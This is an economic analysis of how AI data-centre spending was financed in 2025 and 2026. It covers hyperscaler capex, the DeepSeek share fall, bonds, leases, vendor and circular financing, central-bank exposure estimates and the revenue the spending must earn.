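### Which investors needed AGI

Investors can fund AI data centres without believing in AGI, but whether the investment makes sense without AGI depends mostly on total spending across the industry. If each dollar of equipment has to bring in 30 cents a year after running costs to cover depreciation and investors' returns, the $500 billion Aschenbrenner forecast for 2026 would have to bring in $150 billion a year. The $8 trillion he forecast for 2030 would have to bring in $2.4 trillion a year, not counting equipment bought in earlier years.

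Good software sales could conceivably support the 2026 figure. According to an estimate cited by You and Bye, the generative AI industry had annualized revenue of about $175 billion in June 2026, although running costs take a large part of that. The 2030 figure, which is close to half of global spending on information technology when Appenzeller made his comparison, makes sense only if AI replaces a good deal of paid work.

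People who did not especially believe in AGI could therefore support large budgets for the next few years. The chipmaker AMD forecast a $400 billion market for AI chips by 2027, which Aschenbrenner took to imply more than $700 billion of total AI spending. He remarked that AMD was surely much less convinced of AGI than he was. Meta could justify its purchases with better advertising, and Microsoft with the growth of its cloud business.

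For many projects, AGI only has to cover a shortfall. Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion. It will earn $80 billion in today's money if AI remains ordinary software, and $1 trillion if AGI arrives. With p as the chance of AGI, the project pays when

p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 80 > 100

which is true whenever p is above about 2 percent. If ordinary software would earn nothing, p has to be above 10 percent. An investor who puts the chance of AGI at 3 percent and one who puts it at 50 percent would both build the first project, so the decision to build does not reveal which of them is right about their motives or how much either is counting on AGI.

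### The DeepSeek share fall

Six days after the Stargate announcement, investors abruptly changed their minds about how many chips AI would need. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had released a model called R1 that performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model. DeepSeek had also reported that the final training run for the model R1 was built on cost $5.6 million. That figure covered rented chip time and left out research, earlier experiments and staff, but it was far smaller than the sums American companies were discussing.

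On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, and the company lost nearly $600 billion of market value, a one-day record for any company. The chip company Broadcom also fell 17 percent, Oracle 14 percent, and the power producer Constellation Energy 21 percent. But Microsoft lost only 2 percent, and Meta and Apple rose. Investors sold shares in companies that supply chips and electricity for AI, and they seem to have thought that cheaper models might help some of the companies that use them. The fall is therefore poor evidence that investors had stopped expecting AI to pay off eventually.

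AI revenue did not change on January 27, 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell. Nvidia's sales were $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended the day before, and $44.1 billion in the next quarter.

The hyperscalers kept their budgets or raised them. Two days after the fall, Microsoft reaffirmed its plan to spend $80 billion in the financial year to June 2025, and Meta reaffirmed its plan to spend $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025. Both had chosen those figures before the fall. The guidance from Alphabet and Amazon is more informative because they issued new figures the following week. Alphabet planned to spend about $75 billion in 2025, up from $52.5 billion, and Amazon about $100 billion, up from $83 billion.

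Pessimists read DeepSeek's result as a sign that much of this spending was unnecessary, because if a lab could train a leading model for a few million dollars, nobody needed a cluster costing tens of billions. Nadella replied by citing the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal. Altman also wrote, in his essay published two weeks after the fall, that lower prices lead to much more use. But more use doesn't always increase demand for chips. If the computation needed for a task falls tenfold, demand grows only if people run more than ten times as many tasks. If they run five times as many, demand halves.

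Amodei argued instead that the cost of a given level of AI had already been falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months old. By his account, DeepSeek was a strong competitor whose costs were close to the existing trend, and labs would put any savings into training better models. AI revenue and chip purchases grew rapidly over the next eighteen months, which fits Nadella's and Amodei's views much better than the pessimists'.

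The episode is evidence against the idea that companies simply follow the stock market's expectations when setting capex. It is weaker evidence on whether they follow the expectations of their own managers, who may have agreed with Amodei from the start. The shock was also short, since Nvidia regained 9 percent the next day. The hyperscalers had their own cash and could build without first reassuring shareholders. Companies that depended on lenders or on selling new shares had less freedom to ignore nervous investors.

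## 2025 and 2026: debt, leases and suppliers' money fill the gap

In January 2025 the hyperscalers could ignore nervous shareholders because they paid for data centres from their own cash. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta then fell 70 percent, from $209.1 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026, according to Fitzgerald.

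Much of the decline in free cash flow came in the third quarter of 2026. The twelve-month total was still $150.6 billion in June 2026. Each new total replaces the oldest quarter with the newest, so free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 must have been about $88 billion lower than in the third quarter of 2025. Capex was about $96 billion higher, enough to account for the whole difference. Another quarter with the same year-on-year drop would take the twelve-month total below zero. Some of the decline may be temporary, since Alphabet's free cash flow of negative $9.1 billion for the quarter partly reflects a European Commission fine and inventory for the AI systems it sells.

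The hyperscalers therefore turned to outside money, which AI labs and smaller data centre companies had needed from the start. It came in several forms, which differ mainly in who loses money if AI revenue falls short.

### Corporate bonds

A company that sells a bond receives cash now, pays interest every year and repays the amount borrowed on a fixed date. An ordinary bond is a claim on the whole company, so bondholders lose money only if the whole company cannot pay. If Meta's AI products fail, Meta still pays its bondholders from its advertising revenue, and its shareholders bear the loss through lower profits.

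Borrowing of this kind grew quickly. The US Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November 2026 has a new section on debt in the data centre boom. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, about five times the $130 billion issued in all of 2023, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Such debt rose from less than 6 percent of borrowing by financially strong (investment-grade) companies outside finance in 2023 to about 31 percent in 2026.

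The Bank of England expected the hyperscalers alone to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 figure, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). With chip makers and data centre operators included, the industry was borrowing more than the British government. The Bank put the hyperscalers' share of investment-grade issuance at about 8 percent, lower than the Fed's 31 percent because the Bank counted fewer borrowers and compared them with a larger market.

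A year earlier, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. That averages about $500 billion a year in outside funding. Companies raised more than that in the first ten months of 2026, although the Fed's measure may include some debt that replaced older loans.

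Heavy borrowing can also make later projects harder to justify. The Bank of England thought AI investment might be pushing up interest rates around the world. Under the expected-return rule, if the return investors want rises from 10 to 12 percent, chips that had to earn 30 cents on the dollar must earn 32, or 7 percent more. A building that loses 4 percent of its value a year must earn 16 cents instead of 14, or 14 percent more. Higher rates therefore weaken the case for buildings more than the case for chips. Data centres made up about 35 percent of Alphabet's technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026, and servers and networking equipment made up the rest.

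### Meta's Louisiana site

A special-purpose vehicle is a separate company set up to own one project and borrow against it. Meta used one for a data centre campus in Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital announced a joint venture to develop the campus at a cost of about $27 billion. Funds managed by Blue Owl took 80 percent of the venture and Meta kept 20 percent. Most of the money came from investors who bought bonds backed by the project.

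Meta agreed to rent the whole campus once it was finished, and its rent repays the investors. The first lease lasts only four years, with options to extend. Few lenders would finance such a building on a four-year lease, so Meta added a residual value guarantee for the first sixteen years. If Meta leaves during that time and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a cap.

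If AI revenue disappoints and Meta keeps the lease, Meta bears the loss because it still owes the rent. If Meta ends the lease, it pays out on the guarantee, and any loss the guarantee does not cover falls first on the venture's owners and then on the bondholders. The bondholders are therefore relying mainly on Meta, much as if they had bought Meta's own bonds.

The Fed noted, however, that such arrangements let strong companies support weaker projects "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets" of the strong ones. According to Fitzgerald, Meta now has such projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion. Meta's 20 percent share comes to $8.2 billion, and other investors supply the remaining $32.8 billion. Fitzgerald, who has followed these companies' budgets for years, did not know whether Meta's share would appear in its reported capex. When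 a company uses such vehicles, its capex understates how much it is causing others to build, and its free cash flow looks better than if it had built everything itself.

### Leases and purchase commitments

Most leases are simpler than Meta's. A developer finds land and a power supply, and a hyperscaler signs a lease of perhaps fifteen years. The developer then uses the signed lease to borrow the construction money. Under American accounting rules, the tenant records the lease as a liability only when it can use the building, which may be years after signing. Until then, the obligation appears in the notes to its accounts.

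The Fed found that seven companies had more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. If AI sales disappoint, the tenant loses money because it still owes rent on a building it doesn't need. The developer and its lenders lose money if the tenant cannot pay, or if the building is so late that the tenant can withdraw from the lease.

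Purchase commitments cover chips, electricity and computing capacity. Many are take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays for an agreed quantity even if it uses less. At the same seven companies, take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees came to more than $2 trillion. Alphabet reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, plus $152 billion of leases not yet begun and other obligations. The purchase commitments equal about four and a half years of Alphabet's capex at its 2026 rate.

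These contracts change what a spending rule can predict. Once a company has signed, its budget in year t has a floor as well as a funding limit:

K(t) ≤ B(t) ≤ funding limit

K(t) is what the company must pay in year t under contracts it has already signed. Suppose a company signed contracts in 2026 that oblige it to pay $100 billion in 2028, and its AI revenue in 2027 is half of what it expected. The revenue-tied rule would also halve its budget, but the company must still spend at least $100 billion unless suppliers agree to renegotiate. Spending in 2028 then reflects what managers expected in 2026. If the funding limit falls below K(t), the company cannot meet its obligations.

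### Loans secured on chips

Neoclouds are newer companies that rent out AI chips. They have no large established business and often pay high interest, so they offer lenders the chips as security. CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, used this method early, borrowing $2.3 billion against Nvidia chips in 2023.

The neocloud first signs a rental contract with a customer, such as an AI lab. It then sets up a subsidiary to own the chips and hold the contract, and the subsidiary borrows most of the purchase price. Rent goes first to running costs, then to the lender, and the neocloud keeps what remains. If the subsidiary stops paying, the lender can seize the chips.

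A hypothetical loan shows how a small fall in rental income can leave a borrower unable to cover its repayments. A neocloud buys $100 million of chips with $20 million of its own money and an $80 million loan at 10 percent interest, which it repays in equal instalments of $25.2 million a year over four years. The chips earn $35 million a year in rent and cost $5 million a year to run, so $4.8 million is left after the repayments. A fall in rent of about 14 percent would wipe out that surplus, and after any larger fall the neocloud would have to find the money elsewhere or default.

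The neocloud's owners lose first in that case, and the lender depends on the resale value of the chips. That value would probably be low, because the fall in demand that cut the rent would also cut the price of used chips.

Chip makers sometimes take on part of this risk. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports the Fed's finding that chip makers guarantee the future value of chips used as collateral, so that AI companies can borrow to buy them. If a chip maker guarantees that the chips above will be worth $30 million after four years and they sell for only $10 million, it owes up to $20 million. It would have to make these payments on past sales while its new sales were falling.

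### Equity rounds and the labs' promises

AI labs have covered most of their losses by selling shares. Equity is the safest money for a lab to take because the lab never has to repay it, and shareholders bear the loss if revenue falls short. However, a lab that needs new equity every year depends on investors' expectations each time, and it would find shares hardest to sell just after bad news.

OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026, with $50 billion from Amazon (some of it conditional), $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank. Amazon and Nvidia sell AI chips or computing power, so nearly three-quarters of the money came from companies that could expect to get some of it back as sales.

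Labs have promised to spend far more than they have raised. OpenAI planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030. Fortune reported in November 2026 that a securities filing by Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is nearly fourteen times Anthropic's annualized revenue of $65 billion at the end of July. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would average about $90 billion a year, still well above that revenue. Over five years, they would average $179 billion.

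Anthropic had been growing so fast that neither figure was absurd. But commitments of this size make Amodei's warning about bankruptcy a more practical concern. A bankruptcy would hurt Anthropic's shareholders and also the companies that build capacity for it, which would still owe their own rent and interest and would have to find other customers for that capacity.

### Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI

In vendor financing, a supplier helps its customer pay for its products. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a nonbinding letter of intent under which OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia would buy up to $100 billion of OpenAI shares as the systems came into use, which would help OpenAI cover its computing costs. If OpenAI's revenue fell short, Nvidia's shareholders would lose on both the stake in OpenAI and future chip sales. In February 2026 Nvidia promised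 $30 billion, less than a third of the original maximum.

Under an agreement announced in October 2025, AMD instead granted OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, and OpenAI planned to install 6 gigawatts of AMD chips. OpenAI earns the right to buy the shares in stages, as it installs more chips and AMD's share price reaches a series of targets, the last of which is $600. At that price the full package would be worth $96 billion, and OpenAI could sell shares to help pay for the chips.

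The warrant works like a volume discount paid in shares. AMD's existing shareholders bear the cost because their ownership is diluted. If OpenAI's revenue falls short and it stops buying, AMD never issues the remaining shares. AMD would lose sales it had hoped for, but unlike Nvidia, it would not hold shares in a struggling customer.

### One dollar through a circular deal

Critics call these deals circular because the supplier's money comes back to it as sales. Suppose a lab earns $1 from subscribers and spends it on computing from a cloud company. The cloud company spends half of what it receives on chips and the rest on buildings, electricity and other costs. A chip maker then invests $1 in the lab, and the lab spends that on computing too.

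| | Without the investment | With the investment |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's revenue | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Cloud company's revenue | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Chip maker's revenue | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Total revenue booked | $2.50 | $4.00 |
| Money from customers outside the industry | $1.00 | $1.00 |

The $1 investment adds $1.50 to the three companies' reported revenue and nothing to outside demand. The cloud company books the full dollar as revenue, and the chip maker books 50 cents. The lab books no revenue because it received the dollar for shares, not for its product.

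If the chip maker then invests its extra 50 cents in the lab, the cloud company gains another 50 cents of revenue and the chip maker another 25. If this cycle repeats without end, the first dollar produces $2 of cloud revenue (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) and $1 of chip revenue, still without a new subscriber.

These arrangements can be legitimate. The chip maker owns shares that may become valuable, and suppliers in many industries finance their customers, as carmakers do when they lend to car buyers. But a car buyer usually repays the loan from wages unrelated to the car industry, while a lab can make its investors' money back only from AI sales or by persuading later investors to pay more for the shares. If the lab fails, the chip maker in the example will have spent $1 to sell 50 cents' worth of extra chips.

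OpenAI's 2025 revenue from customers covered about 39% of its $34 billion in costs. Some of those costs, such as staff shares, did not use cash, but investors had to cover much of the shortfall, and not all of them were suppliers. This is a large dependence on outside money, but it also rules out the harshest criticism, that AI companies only pass the same money around.

Circular deals make revenue harder to use as evidence. A cloud company that builds data centres because its sales are rising appears to follow the revenue-tied rule, but if a lab bought those services with investors' money, the revenue reflects the investors' expectations. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) similarly warns that circular financing makes "intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

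### The central banks' totals

The Fed's figures for leases, contracts and guarantees add up to more than $3 trillion. The Bank of England put the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. These and several other figures circulated widely in November 2026, but adding them together may be misleading.

| Estimate | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fed, debt issued by October 2026 | Over $680 billion | New borrowing tied to advanced computing |
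| Fed, public debt outstanding | Over $1.1 trillion | What such borrowers still owe, without most private loans |
| Fed, leases not yet begun | Over $1 trillion | Future rent at seven companies |
| Fed, contracts and guarantees | Over $2 trillion | Take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees at the same seven |
| Fed, exposure of the largest US banks | Close to $1 trillion | Exposure to technology firms, developers, private lenders and utilities |
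| Bank of England, hyperscalers | Just over $4 trillion | Debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities |

Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, lists the Bank of England's six companies as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, five of which are also among the Fed's seven. The Bank's total includes debt that the companies have already issued, while the Fed's $3 trillion leaves it out. Fed Governor Michael Barr expected the seven companies' own debt to pass $800 billion before the end of 2026, and adding it would bring the Fed's total close to the Bank's. The two estimates therefore seem to measure roughly the same thing.

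A single project can also appear in several rows. Suppose a developer borrows $8 billion to build a $10 billion data centre, a hyperscaler signs a lease with $15 billion of rent over its life, and a bank lends $2 billion to a fund that bought some of the developer's debt. Adding the three amounts gives $25 billion for a $10 billion building. The amounts overlap because the developer will use the rent to repay its debt, and the fund will use its share of those repayments to repay the bank.

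Future payments are also worth less than debt due today, and the Fed did not discount them. If companies pay $1 trillion of rent evenly over fifteen years, its present value at 6 percent interest is about $650 billion. A company pays on a guarantee only if something goes wrong, so a $10 billion guarantee with a one in ten chance of a full payout has an expected cost of $1 billion. Barr described the $3 trillion as a "potential maximum nominal value". EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) likewise notes that the $4 trillion measures obligations, not losses.

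Even estimates of new debt differ. One market estimate for 2026 was $599 billion. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), the Fed's $680 billion includes public deals and private securities that large institutions can resell, but not debt that companies place directly with a few investors. Total borrowing is therefore probably higher than $680 billion, though nobody has a complete count.

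### Who holds the risk

Large technology companies hold much of the risk through their leases and guarantees. The Fed thought these companies might absorb losses from weaker companies and that their balance sheets understated their exposure. Life insurers, funds that buy high-yield bonds issued by financially weaker companies, and business development companies (investment funds that lend to smaller firms) hold riskier slices of the developers' debt.

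Banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure across nearly every link in the chain. That does not mean they expect to lose anything like that amount, and the Fed still described the banking system as sound. The concern is that the same revenue shortfall could hurt many borrowers at once. A bank might lend to a developer, the developer's tenant and a fund that holds the developer's bonds, and find that all three depend on the same lab's sales. Barr warned that complex financing can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

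The Fed compared the boom with the building of broadband networks in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Until 2026, strong cash flow let hyperscalers borrow less than building on this scale would otherwise have required.

### Signs of strain in autumn 2026

Lenders kept lending but became more selective. A bond's spread is the extra interest it pays over a safe government bond, so a wider spread means that investors see more risk. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Fed's report, states that across all industries, spreads on investment-grade corporate bonds had changed little, while high-yield spreads had widened slightly. The Bank of England found wider spreads among lower-rated borrowers linked to AI and warned that weaker borrowers would pay more to refinance their loans.

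Some private lenders were also under pressure. Share prices of business development companies had fallen, investors were withdrawing more money than they put in, and funds were limiting withdrawals. These companies lend to many industries, so AI may not be the cause. But they hold some of the riskier data centre debt, and withdrawals leave them with less to lend to neoclouds.

Professional investors had become more worried as well. The New York Fed surveyed 23 market contacts in September and October 2026, and 87 percent named AI as a leading risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent of 20 contacts in the spring. They mentioned uncertain returns on capex and a possible fall in AI shares. The sample is small, and contacts who named AI as a risk may still have been willing to lend.

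In November, companies listed on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week, with Nvidia leading the fall, and then recovered part of it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November, so the fall may be a weaker sign of lower expected AI demand than its size suggests. Lower share prices still affect financing, because companies can raise less money by selling shares and buy less when they pay with them.

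The pattern fits the financing hierarchy that Fazzari and colleagues described in 1988. Companies used their own cash first and borrowed heavily once it ran short, and lenders charged the weakest borrowers more. Amazon's free cash flow was negative in the third quarter of 2026, but in October its management told analysts "We can fund this plan" and said it expected to spend meaningfully more in 2027. A company that spent only its spare cash would have slowed its spending as free cash flow approached zero.

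## 2026: AI revenue surges and spending stays ahead

Amazon was among the companies planning to spend more after their free cash flow had turned negative. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. AI revenue was growing faster than capex but from a much smaller base, so the dollar gap between them kept widening.

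### Capex in 2025 and 2026

Amounts are in billions of dollars and include finance leases at Amazon.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth on a year earlier | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 118% | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 114% | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | About 30% | Over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
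| Meta | 34.9 | 80% | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210 | 84% | Over 640 | 720–740 |

By the end of September the four companies had spent about $515 billion, so they needed to spend at least $205 billion more in the last quarter to meet their plans. Vanguard puts the hyperscalers' total spending at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, a rise of 87 percent.

Alphabet's capex rose every quarter, from $24 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $51.4 billion a year later. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that the latest figure was about $12 billion more than Google Services' operating income.

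Like Amazon, Alphabet gave no number for 2027, but it expected its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thought the four companies would probably spend $1 trillion. Vanguard reports an analysts' consensus of $1.1 trillion for 2027 and roughly the same amount every year to 2030, so 2027 would be the last year of rapid growth.

Meta is the hardest of the four to connect to AI sales, because it has no large cloud business to rent out its computers. It told investors that Muse, its AI system, was very expensive to run, but that it expected to cut that cost to a tenth within a year. It said Muse would then be profitable "once the revenue lines are at scale", so Meta was buying computers in expectation of future sales.

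### Revenue at the labs and the clouds

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's revenue that quarter was $10 billion. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November.

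The table compares the two labs' revenue with Vanguard's capex totals, in billions of dollars. Anthropic's 2026 figure assumes that fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's $17 billion. It adds that amount to the $33.2 billion in revenue for the first nine months reported in AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

| | 2025 | 2026 |
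|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler capex | 416 | 777 |
| Anthropic's revenue | 4.5 | About 50 |
| OpenAI's revenue | 13.1 | More than 27 |
| Capex per dollar of the two labs' revenue | $24 | About $10 |
| Capex minus the two labs' revenue | 398 | About 700 |

Revenue more than quadrupled while capex less than doubled, so capex per dollar of revenue fell by more than half. The dollar gap between them still grew by about $300 billion. If revenue keeps growing several times faster than capex, it will eventually close the gap, but a year of slow revenue growth would leave the gap very large.

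Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed during 2026, from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Most of the third quarter's growth may have come early, because annualized revenue was reported at $65 billion at the end of July, or about $5.4 billion a month, and the quarter averaged $5.7 billion a month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

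Cloud revenue growth accelerated over the same months. In the first quarter, Google Cloud grew 63 percent and Microsoft's Azure 40 percent, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results*. In the third quarter, Google Cloud grew 103 percent to $30.7 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Azure grew 48 percent that quarter. The figures for both businesses include ordinary cloud computing as well as AI.

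Some AI revenue may also replace older revenue. Growth in Google's search sales slowed from 19 percent in the first quarter to 17 percent in the second and 12 percent in the third. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that investors feared AI was taking business away from search. Alphabet's Sundar Pichai said that AI was making people search more, but the company's shares fell almost 13 percent the next day.

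### Counting each dollar once

Adding the labs' revenue to the cloud companies' revenue counts some money twice. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If it paid all of that to companies that rent out computers, Anthropic and its suppliers together booked $27 billion, but Anthropic's customers had paid only $17 billion. The correction is:

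money from outside customers = labs' revenue + cloud AI revenue − labs' payments to clouds

The subtraction also removes rent that labs pay with investors' money.

Nobody publishes all three terms, but the available figures limit how much of Google Cloud's growth Anthropic could have caused. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue rose by $15.6 billion in a year. Anthropic's total compute bill was growing fourfold a year, so it rose by about $7.5 billion. Even if every extra dollar went to Google, that would explain less than half of the increase. Google Cloud's growth also came partly from sales of complete systems built from Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and this limit does not cover those sales. A finance company can buy such systems with borrowed money and lease them to Anthropic.

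Generative AI revenue across the whole market was approaching $200 billion a year in August, according to an estimate cited by You and Bye. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue and OpenAI's $50 billion add up to $118 billion, more than half of that total. The rest went to other sellers of AI, though some of it may still be double counted.

Revenue at Anthropic, the lab whose sales grew fastest, overtook its spending on compute in 2026. In 2025 it had spent about $1.50 on compute for each dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on compute for research and development, against revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. That was 74 cents per dollar of revenue, and the figure fell to about 59 cents in the third quarter.

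### What the 2026 capex has to earn

Working in yearly amounts avoids the mismatch between lifetime and annual revenue in Cahn's calculation. In each year, the owner of a data centre has to cover running costs, depreciation and the return that investors want:

revenue needed = (S / L + B / 20 + r × K) / m

K is total capex, S the part spent on servers and networking equipment, and B the part spent on buildings. L is the servers' life in years, and r is the required return. The margin m is the share of revenue left after running costs such as electricity and staff, but before depreciation.

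The midpoint of the four companies' plans gives K = $730 billion. Applying Alphabet's split, 65 percent for servers and networking equipment and 35 percent for data centres, to all four companies gives S = $474 billion and B = $256 billion. Alphabet generally expects its servers to last six years and its data centres 7 to 40 years. The formula uses an assumed life of 20 years for data centres.

With a 10 percent return, the yearly cost is:

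- $79 billion of depreciation on servers
- $13 billion of depreciation on buildings
- $73 billion of return on the whole $730 billion

These add up to $165 billion. The revenue needed is that total divided by the margin before depreciation. In the third quarter, Google Cloud's operating income after depreciation was $11.1 billion, or 36 percent of its revenue. Alphabet's depreciation across all its businesses was $8.4 billion. Google Cloud's margin before depreciation would be 36 percent if none of that depreciation belonged to it and 63 percent if all of it did. At a margin of 50 percent, about the middle of that range, the revenue needed is $330 billion a year.

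| Life of servers | Margin of 40 percent | Margin of 50 percent | Margin of 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $412 billion | $330 billion | $275 billion |
| 4 years | $511 billion | $409 billion | $341 billion |
| 3 years | $610 billion | $488 billion | $407 billion |

Halving the life of the servers raises the requirement by about half. The life of the buildings matters less. At a 50 percent margin, the requirement would fall from $330 billion to $317 billion with 40-year buildings and rise to $377 billion with 7-year buildings. Each extra percentage point of return adds about $15 billion.

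The $330 billion figure is slightly high because it applies the full 10 percent return to equipment that is losing value. If owners recovered their investment and return in equal yearly amounts, like mortgage payments, they would need $278 billion. The $330 billion figure also counts all capex as AI spending. If about $150 billion was ordinary capex, as in 2022, the original calculation gives $262 billion.

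These sums are what data centre owners must receive. Customers may have to pay more, because AI labs also have to pay their staff. If customers bought only from labs that spent 59% of their revenue on compute, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, they would have to pay about $560 billion for the owners to receive $330 billion. The AI market was then approaching $200 billion. The real requirement is lower, because companies also use the computers for advertising and ordinary cloud services.

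A calculation for a single site gives a more encouraging result. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) puts the capital cost of a data centre at $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt. On the same assumptions, a gigawatt has to earn its owner about $12 billion a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 was close to that, at about $10.5 billion per gigawatt, but it could not have paid all of it to the data centres' owners.

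Much of the equipment bought in 2026 was not yet in use, so comparing its cost with revenue in 2027 and 2028 is fairer. The two labs' combined annualized revenue grew 3.5 times in the first eight months of 2026. If revenue across the whole market tripled again, to $600 billion, it could cover the 2026 capex. But it would also have to pay for the $416 billion of capex from 2025, which requires another $188 billion a year by the same method. A further $1.1 trillion of capex in 2027 would add almost $500 billion to the revenue required each year. Revenue therefore has to keep growing fast for as long as capex does, and for some time afterwards.

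Reported profits do not yet include most of this cost. Alphabet's depreciation rose 49 percent over the year while its capex rose 114 percent. If Alphabet spends $200 billion in 2026, those purchases will eventually add about $6 billion a quarter to its depreciation.

### How spending made sales possible

It would be a mistake to treat the revenue as something that happened separately from the spending. A lab can sell only as much as its computers can serve:

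sales = the smaller of demand and capacity

If customers want $14 billion of a lab's services but it has the computers to provide only $10 billion, adding enough computers to provide another $3 billion of services would raise its sales by $3 billion. Adding enough to provide another $6 billion would raise sales by only $4 billion and leave some computers idle.

In 2026 demand for AI capacity often seems to have exceeded supply. S&P Global reported in March that this was the case at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, and Microsoft's Amy Hood was still saying the same in October. These companies have an interest in telling investors that their new data centers will be full. The technology analyst Nick Patience also cites a November survey in which 62 percent of companies using Claude and 37 percent of those using ChatGPT said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30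 days. Some of them may only have reached the allowance on a cheap plan, so the survey probably overstates the shortage.

Anthropic's spending is stronger evidence. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates that the company bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts in the third quarter. That is about half of its compute bill, and according to Anthropic's filing, such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. Anthropic would have little reason to pay a premium for extra computers while others stood idle.

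Anthropic's pricing complicates this account. A company that cannot serve all its customers would normally raise prices, but price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Competition may have forced the cuts. Newer models may also have been cheaper to run, so the lower prices do not necessarily mean that Anthropic had spare capacity.

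The supply of chips grew more slowly than AI revenue. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. AI revenue could grow faster partly because each unit of computing power could do more work. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

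Construction delays also limited spending. Microsoft cut its 2026 capex plan from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, so the cut is not evidence of weaker demand.

### How sales led to more spending

More computing capacity cannot explain the whole surge in sales, because customers also had to want the product. You and Bye suggest that AI coding agents became good enough around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue then more than tripled in a single quarter, much faster than anyone could build data centres.

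Companies raised their spending plans as sales grew. In January 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together planned to spend $490 billion to $520 billion that year. By July they planned to spend $545 billion to $570 billion, about 10 percent more at the midpoint. The timing is consistent with higher sales leading managers to expect more demand. However, some of the increase probably went to higher component prices. Techzine reported that memory for AI was in short supply and that Samsung earned a record 72 percent margin on memory chips.

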